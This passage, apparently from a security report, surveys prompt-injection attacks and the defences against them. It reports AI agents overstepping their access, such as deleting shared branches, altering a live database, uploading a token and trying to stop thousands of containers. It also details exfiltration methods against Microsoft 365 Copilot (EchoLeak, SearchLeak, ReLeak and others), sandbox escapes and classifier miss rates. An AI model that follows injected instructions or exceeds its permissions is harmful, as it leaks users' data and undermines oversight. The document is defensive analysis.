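A prompt injection may need only one tool call, and the attacker needs no expertise to check whether the stolen email arrived. The Constitutional Classifiers would look much worse if a single successful attack counted as failure. In the 2025 bounty, at least four reports contained a half-detailed answer to even the most resistant question, and more than 30 contained one for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to earn points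 with long or harmless text. Anthropic similarly disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already public.

A jailbreaker has to send every attempt through the operator's service, so the operator can ban the account. The AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. The institute says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It also recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges each request separately can't detect them.

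In a prompt injection attack, the flagged account belongs to the victim. The attacker only needs to send an email or publish a web page, so the operator may have no attacker account to ban. Monitoring across accounts could still help when an attacker sends the same message to thousands of mailboxes or tests attacks on their own agent. It would do little against a single email written for one target.

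### Classifiers against prompt injection

Classifiers can still reduce injections without most of these advantages. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with and without the probes. The attacker made 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. In the browser test, the protected agent also had a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

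| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
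| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful coding attacks by 77% to 85%, which is valuable protection against an attacker who gets one try. But with 200 tries, the stronger attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and all 40 on Opus 5. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Gray Swan had trained the attacking software on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker would know less about the target and would risk detection with each attempt.

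In the computer-use test, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded without the probes, so the probes had almost nothing to stop. The browser result of 0% looks best, but it is weak evidence about adaptive attackers because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody had revised them to get past the new safeguards.

The underlying models have also improved. On Gray Swan's benchmark of injections from public contests, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen against Fable 5.1 without the probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But such figures depend heavily on the attacks in the benchmark. Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios.

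The coding results also show that one filter can weaken protection against another kind of attack. In the test with the stronger attacker, Fable's cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. Without the probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the requests that trigger a cybersecurity filter may also contain the more effective attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

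## Data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most of the tests so far involved a model with one or two defences. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, had an injection detector and several fixed rules to stop data from leaving. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security got past all of them with one email. They named the attack EchoLeak. It became public in June 2025 and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of software flaws.

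Copilot answers a question by searching the user's emails, files and chats and putting whatever looks relevant into the model's context. Only employees can use it, but an outsider can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which that email contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee asks an ordinary work question, the search brings up the attacker's email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive item in its context and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes that item. When the browser requests the image, the attacker receives the address and the sensitive item in it.

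Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything. But the attack only works if the victim asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. To make that likely, Aim wrote a long email covering many routine office subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it.

### Four defences and their gaps

Microsoft's first defense was a classifier meant to keep injections out of the context. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee who received the email, without mentioning Copilot, AI or assistants. People routinely ask each other to collect information, and the classifier let this request through. Reddy and Gujral (2025) say in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the classifier would have flagged a crude order telling Copilot to ignore its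 instructions. Ravia thinks subtler injections are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and partly blames a shortage of realistic training examples.

The second defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that has more than one way to write a link. The defence recognised the usual way but missed another. It had the same gap for images, which were more useful to the attacker because a browser loads them without a click.

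The third defence stopped the image at first. Copilot's web page has a content security policy that lists the sites the browser may load images from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser didn't contact it.

But the list had dozens of entries, mostly Microsoft's own sites, and some of those sites will fetch content from any address they receive, for example to show a preview. Aim first found a service like this in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen text inside. The policy restricted only the browser's connections, so it did not stop Teams from contacting the attacker's server.

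Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation of the email might have alerted the victim. The email included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

### Rules with holes in them

In EchoLeak, the filter and the deterministic rules both failed to stop the attack. The two rules, link removal and the browser policy, did not malfunction. Link removal reliably deleted the links it recognised, and the browser reliably refused unlisted sites, but neither guaranteed that data couldn't leave.

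Developers can repair the rules more reliably than the classifier. Once someone finds an unrecognised link format or a listed site that relays requests, a developer can close that gap completely, whatever wording the next attacker uses. But a developer who retrains a classifier on the EchoLeak email still can't tell which rewordings will get past it. The rules also made the attack considerably harder. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

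None of the four defences checked for what Ravia considers the clearest warning sign, an "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction from outside the organisation caused the model to select data from inside it. To catch this, software has to track where the instruction and the data came from, because the email's wording and the image's address are not enough. Microsoft researchers are trying to do this with information-flow labels.

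One remedy Reddy and Gujral recommend is to put tags around external text and tell the model not to follow commands inside them. This resembles Spotlighting, which did little to stop the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Another is to make access to data depend on where a request came from, which is much closer to the missing check. Reddy and Gujral worked from Aim's published account and didn't test their proposals on Copilot.

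### From report to fix

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, while Goldman reports that the process took five months. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss called five months very long for a flaw like this. One reason, Gruss said, was that the problem was so new that involving the right Microsoft teams and explaining it to them took time.

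Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure also said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Outsiders can't verify this because only Microsoft can search its server logs. Aim also knew of no affected customers.

The basic method was already familiar. Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen this kind of theft in a dozen products, and classed EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft had blocked theft through images in Bing Chat in 2023, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, credits Microsoft as the first vendor to fix the problem.

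### The attacks that followed

A later attack targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The data-security company Varonis disclosed it in *Reprompt* on 14 January 2026. The attack used a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site with a prompt written into the address. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. The prompt told Copilot to fetch a page from the attacker's server and to include the victim's personal details in the page's address.

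A safeguard in Copilot removed sensitive details from only the first such request. In Varonis's test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from its first request but included the phrase when it repeated the request. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so anyone who inspected the original link couldn't tell what the attacker would steal. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

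Rehberger had meanwhile found another way to steal data through the business version, an attack he called Copirate 365. In autumn 2025, he noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft had restricted images in these pages, but the rules for downloading fonts were looser, and a request for a font can carry stolen text in its address just as a request for an image can. The page preview was hidden until the user opened it, but Rehberger injected text telling Copilot to open it, and Copilot did. In one demonstration, a user typed a greeting to Copilot in a shared Word document, and the document's hidden instructions made Copilot find an email and leak it.

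Embrace The Red also reports that the lists of allowed sites varied between the products that contained Copilot, so a browser might refuse a request from Copilot in one product and allow it in another. Some lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. Rehberger concluded that such lists were too loosely managed to be a reliable boundary for Copilot.

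In June 2026, a prompt inside a link also worked against the business version. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the link opened Copilot's company search, and the prompt made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in an image address. Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

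The request went to Bing, which was on the list of allowed sites. Bing's image search fetches images from any address it receives, so it delivered the stolen text to the attacker. EchoLeak had used the same kind of relay through a different Microsoft service, and Bing had been on the list that Ravia published a year earlier. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that login codes for other services were an obvious target, since they often stay valid for several minutes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the one click that SearchLeak required.

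Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) described another attack on Copilot Personal. By then, a prompt in a link only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself, and its answer mentioned an undocumented setting that supposedly no longer worked. When they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran without the user pressing Enter. Copilot could then read a connected Gmail account and send the contents out by fetching a page, much as in Reprompt.

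Varonis also found that a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. The instruction would stay active in later conversations, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted it.

The former Aim team, now at Cato Networks, developed the newest attacks, called ReLeak. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction in an email but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. A similar trick had worked in EchoLeak almost two years earlier. The team found three ways to get the data out, two of which again used Microsoft services to contact the attacker's server.

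| Attack | Entry point | Exit path | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image request, relayed by Teams | May or June 2025, up to five months after the report |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Link containing a prompt | Copilot fetches the attacker's page | January 2026, about five months after the report |
| Copirate 365 | Shared document | Font request | 5 March 2026, under five months after the report |
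| SearchLeak | Link containing a prompt | Image request, relayed by Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Link containing a prompt | Copilot fetches the attacker's page | 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Email | Image request relayed by a Microsoft service; link in a saved file that a background service visits; code interpreter | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

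The ReLeak dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the company has fully fixed SearchLeak and records no exploitation. Microsoft reports the same for CoSnitch, but neither notice describes the fix. For CoSnitch, Microsoft credits one of its employees and another researcher alongside Varonis, so more than one team may have found that flaw.

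### The control that would have stopped the most attacks

Microsoft describes links with pre-filled prompts as a practical way to attack an assistant with one click, and notes that most major assistants support them. A rule that lets links fill in a prompt but never run it would have interrupted Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, three of the eight attacks in the table (counting ReLeak as three). Users would only have to press Enter to run the prompt. Some would do so without reading it, so the rule might not have saved every victim.

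Keeping external email away from Copilot would have stopped EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks. Ravia believed that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak, but administrators now have one that might. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox. But for a sales team whose important mail comes from customers, this would remove much of the reason to have Copilot. The same article describes a milder option, in which Microsoft's mail filter tries to block injections before delivery. Copilot can then still use customers' emails, but the protection works only if the filter recognises the attack.

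Taking every site that relays requests off the browser's list would have stopped at most three attacks: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack. The others got data out without using that list, or through a different part of it.

A complete control on outgoing requests would have stopped all eight data thefts. This is partly true by definition, since stealing data requires sending it out. Outgoing requests are still the most useful place to put a rule. Copilot needs private data to be useful and has to read text from strangers, so Embrace The Red argues that the ability to send data out is the only part of the lethal trifecta that developers can realistically restrict.

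The rule would have to check the whole address of each request, because checking only the site let Teams and Bing act as relays. Google and OpenAI have adopted a version of this rule that lets a model open an address on its own only if a search index shows the address is already public. An address containing a freshly stolen password shouldn't be in any index. When Rehberger wrote about Copirate 365, he didn't think Copilot used a similar rule, and he recommends one.

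Even this leaves a small leak. An attacker can publish a separate page for each letter and digit in advance and have the model open them in the order that spells out the secret. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that used prepared addresses this way. Each request carries only one character, so a limit on requests would help protect a long report, which would take thousands of requests to steal, but a six-digit login code takes only six.

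The larger difficulty is finding everything that can send a request. In these eight attacks, requests came from the user's browser, Copilot's page-fetching tool, Teams, Bing, a service that inspects saved files, and a code interpreter. A rule inside the chat window covers only some of these. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the ReLeak attacks got past a sandbox that was documented as blocking outgoing traffic. New features also add ways to send requests, as the page preview did in 2025, so someone has to repeat the search whenever the product changes.

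An exit control also wouldn't have stopped the memory attack in CoSnitch, because the planted instruction could bias Copilot's later answers without sending anything out. In one of Varonis's tests, it made Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

### Microsoft's strategy in 2025 and now

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published the account that divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. The company wrote that it tries to design its products so that an injection can succeed without harming the customer, and so doesn't depend on blocking every injection. It compared this approach to operating system protections that make programming errors harder to exploit.

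Microsoft developed one of the probabilistic defences, Spotlighting. It can mark the start and end of untrusted text, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text so that it looks unlike the user's request. Microsoft also ran a public contest to test such defences. More than 800 people took part, and the company released over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers.

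As a deterministic defence, administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and protects against the whole class. However, although every attack in the table was new in some detail, several were variants of image theft, which Microsoft had first blocked in 2023. EchoLeak used a different notation and a relay, Copirate 365 used fonts, and SearchLeak used a delay and another relay. In Microsoft's favour, nobody has reported a real theft through any of these flaws.

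Microsoft's current advice to developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, assumes that some attacks will succeed. It still recommends both kinds of defence but focuses more on what an agent does after reading hostile text. It advises developers to check whether the agent has drifted from its plan, block risky sequences of tool calls, and grant permissions only for as long as the agent needs them. It also recommends information-flow control, which keeps untrusted content from influencing important decisions. Microsoft warns that these defences make products slower and more complicated, and that the probabilistic ones will sometimes block legitimate work. For Copilot itself, Microsoft describes classifiers at several layers and other measures to limit the damage from injections that get through.

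The last defence in the guidance is to ask the user before a risky action. Copilot in Outlook already works this way, since it can draft an email but the user has to send it. This blocks the most obvious way to get data out, but none of the eight attacks sent data out by email. They got it out by displaying a picture, loading a font, opening a page, saving a file or running code. TechRadar reports that in the ReLeak attacks, Copilot never asked the victim before the data left.

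## Limits on what an agent can reach in Claude Code and ChatGPT

Every theft from Copilot needed a way to send a request out. The bluntest defence is to remove the agent's ability to send requests, its access to private data, or its access to text written by strangers. This removes something the attack needs, but the user also loses whatever the agent could have done with it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

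Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide which power to remove. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by deleting a file or placing an order, or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third ingredient because it includes making changes as well as sending data out.

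Meta's main example is an email assistant. The forbidden version reads mail from anyone, has access to the whole inbox and sends messages by itself, so an attacker could use a spam email to make it collect private messages and forward them. One permitted version still reads everything but can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft. An agent can also switch combinations during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any internal systems.

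Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as labelling every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads web pages and edits a public wiki has no secrets to leak, but a hostile page could still make it vandalise the wiki. An agent that reads untrusted content and private data but can't send anything out can still give its user a false summary. An agent that reads nothing from strangers but can change sensitive systems may still delete the wrong database by mistake. Meta is more careful in its text, where it says that the rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection, doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

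To apply Meta's rule, a developer must also know which text is untrusted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did both in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, a developer might well have counted it as trusted.

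### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code can read and edit a developer's files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and use the internet, so it can easily have all three of Meta's properties. At first, it could read files freely but had to ask permission before editing files, running commands or using the network. In October 2025, Anthropic added an optional sandbox, described in its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

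The operating system enforces the sandbox, using a built-in feature called Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. When a command tries to open a file or a connection, the system blocks anything outside the sandbox's limits. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, so a test script can't get around them by launching another program.

A sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder, unless the user adds others. It cannot connect to the internet directly. Connections go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the site's name against an initially empty list of allowed sites.

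The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could read the developer's login keys and send them out. Without the file limit, it could gain network access by altering a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. For the same reason, the sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings files, even those inside the project folder.

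Credentials are best kept outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent gets a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch, adds the developer's real access token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent can still misuse the permitted branch, but it can't steal the token.

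OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Anthropic's proxy applies least privilege by checking both the credential and whether the action is authorised.

Credentials are less protected on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the developer blocks them. A newer option gives commands a placeholder instead of the secret, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved sites. Developers have to set this up for each credential.

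In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before running commands that stayed within the limits. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

The sandbox is also off by default, doesn't run directly on Windows, and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. To restrict all of these together, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), or a standalone version of the sandbox.

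### A hostile file in a code repository

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks Claude Code to get its tests running. The project's setup guide includes an instruction to run a script first. The script sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server, changes a startup file in the home folder so that the script will run again later, and adds a backdoor to the project's code. Suppose also that the instruction fools the model.

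With the sandbox off, Claude Code asks for permission to run the script. If the developer agrees, the script has all the developer's access and every step succeeds. With the sandbox on and set to approve sandboxed commands automatically, the script starts without a prompt, but some of its steps fail.

| Step | Sandbox off, script approved | Sandbox on, default limits | Sandbox on, stricter limits |
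|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cloud credentials | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Send them to an unknown site | Succeeds | Claude Code asks the developer | Blocked |
| Change the startup file | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Add a backdoor to the project | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

To set the stricter limits, the developer has blocked access to the credentials file and all unlisted sites. The developer has also turned off a feature that lets Claude Code retry a failed command outside the sandbox, normally after asking permission.

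The default limits still leave one decision to a person, but it is easier because a developer is more likely to notice a request to contact an unfamiliar site than a harmful line inside a long script. No version of the sandbox prevents the agent from adding the backdoor, because the agent needs to edit the project to do its job. If the developer later runs the program outside the sandbox, the backdoor runs too.

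Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a hostile repository attack before the model had read anything. In the simplest, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command to run. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before loading the settings.

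### Why human approval weakens

People pay less attention to permission prompts when nearly every request is harmless, even though knowing what they asked for should make them good judges of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off.

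Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

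The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful developer would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue, since the testers all worked under the same artificial conditions.

Having a person review every command in addition to the classifier would have helped little in this test. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's.

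### A classifier that judges actions

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a Claude model. It first decides quickly, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about actions it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

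This brings back a filter, but one that checks actions. Like Meta's AlignmentCheck, it compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request and doesn't receive tool outputs, so rewording a planted instruction doesn't help an attacker unless it also changes the agent's action. Software also removes the agent's explanations, which might otherwise affect the classifier's decision. In the earlier bookkeeper example, the classifier could find the shop owner's request to send the invoices, but it would find no such request if the instruction came from a currency converter's description.

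Hiding the tool outputs from the classifier also removes useful information. If the agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made up the job number.

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Artificial data thefts missed (1,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) |
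|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, even though the agent is trying to help. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier's 17% miss rate on overeager actions is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

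Anthropic later asked Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In the tester study, it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Across both studies, the published miss rates for the full system range from about 6% to 17%, depending on the kind of danger.

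Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without extra safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The same test gives better evidence from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a similar automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Nobody had revised the attacks to get past either reviewer.

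The classifier can block harmful actions that the sandbox allows, but unlike the sandbox, it can be misled by text. In the phishing exercise, the harmful instruction came in the user's own message, which the classifier checks for permission. Auto mode now has a category of actions that it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server, but a model still determines whether an action belongs in that category. Anthropic doesn't consider the classifier an isolation boundary, and advises adding such a boundary when an agent runs unattended.

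### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features from ChatGPT to make data theft harder. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI meant it for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. In June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and small businesses too.

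With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Regular answers may not display images, which removes the route EchoLeak used to send data out. The mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, personal accounts also lose live access to connected services where that access conflicts with these protections.

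In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode mostly removes property C and leaves A and B. Memory stays on, and ChatGPT can still read an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file, and the injection can make its answer wrong.

Connected apps are the largest remaining way for data to leak from organisations, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them in administrator-managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid apps they don't trust and actions that write data where an attacker might see it. Even a read-only app may expose private data that an attacker then steals by another route. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change Codex's network access.

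Claude Code's sandbox lets a developer keep a tool and restrict what it reaches, while ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mostly removes the tool. Lockdown Mode is simpler to use because a personal user turns on one setting instead of maintaining a list of sites. But someone who needs live research has to turn it off, which personal users can do for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks the mode stops or how much useful work it prevents.

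### When an allowed site carries data out

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A proxy limited it to a list of approved sites, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needed to function. Anthropic describes how outside researchers put a hostile file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on the list.

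Teams and Bing had carried data out of Copilot in a similar way. Anthropic's fix was a proxy that also checks whose account a request uses and accepts only the credential it issued for that session. The company now considers each entry on the list to be permission to use every function of the site. That is a serious problem for a site like GitHub, because developers constantly need it and anyone can open an account there to receive stolen files.

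### Flaws in the sandbox

Sandboxes can have flaws too, and Claude Code's had two serious ones in its first six months. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that one version treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow it all. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. The other flaw lasted until about the end of March 2026. The proxy and the operating system could interpret the same site name differently, so the proxy could approve one site while the computer connected to another. Disguised text exploits a similar mismatch between how a detector and a model interpret it.

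Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, complained that Anthropic hadn't warned Claude Code users about either one. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second flaw before his report, and that the fix was public.

Cowork's virtual machine had a more serious weakness. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that the Mac's whole disk was connected to the virtual machine, visible only to the machine's administrator account. Anthropic had written that the agent could see only the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in Linux to gain the administrator account, and the agent could then read and change files all over the Mac. They estimated that this affected about 500,000 users. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without issuing a fix. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default,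 which avoids the problem, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed.

Anthropic had concluded from earlier incidents that standard, widely used components held up and its own additions failed. The Cowork case fits this only partly, because the researchers needed both a flaw in Linux and Anthropic's decision to connect the whole disk to the virtual machine. Anthropic could have limited the damage from any Linux flaw by sharing less with the virtual machine.

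Tools that run outside the sandbox also create gaps. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) describes a flaw in which a sandboxed command on a Mac could redirect an edit to a file outside the project. The command couldn't change that file itself, but Claude Code's editing tool could, because it runs outside the sandbox.

### Damage inside the agent's permissions

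A sandbox can't distinguish a useful action from a harmful one if its limits permit both. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. One tried to change the structure of a live database, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. No attacker was involved, and the agents were using access that people had given them.

Narrower permissions would reduce this kind of damage. An agent that only answers questions about a database can have read-only access, and Cowork can let an agent edit the files in a folder but not delete them. These limits work less well when the task requires a dangerous permission, as when an agent that manages computing jobs has to be able to stop them. Anthropic reports that one such agent tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers, which would have ended training runs on hundreds of graphics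 processors. Auto mode's classifier blocked the command.

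## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, sets separate limits for each request, whereas Claude Code's sandbox applies the same limits whatever the user asks for. In CaMeL, a language model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and ordinary software then carries it out, so an email that the agent opens along the way can't add a step.

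### Willison's two models

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

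Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1` and get a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`, having handled only the names of the two variables. The quarantined model may follow an instruction hidden in the email, but it can't call a tool or write anything the privileged model will read.

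Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model picks its answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can pass the answer on after checking that it is on the list, because an answer from that list can't contain an instruction.

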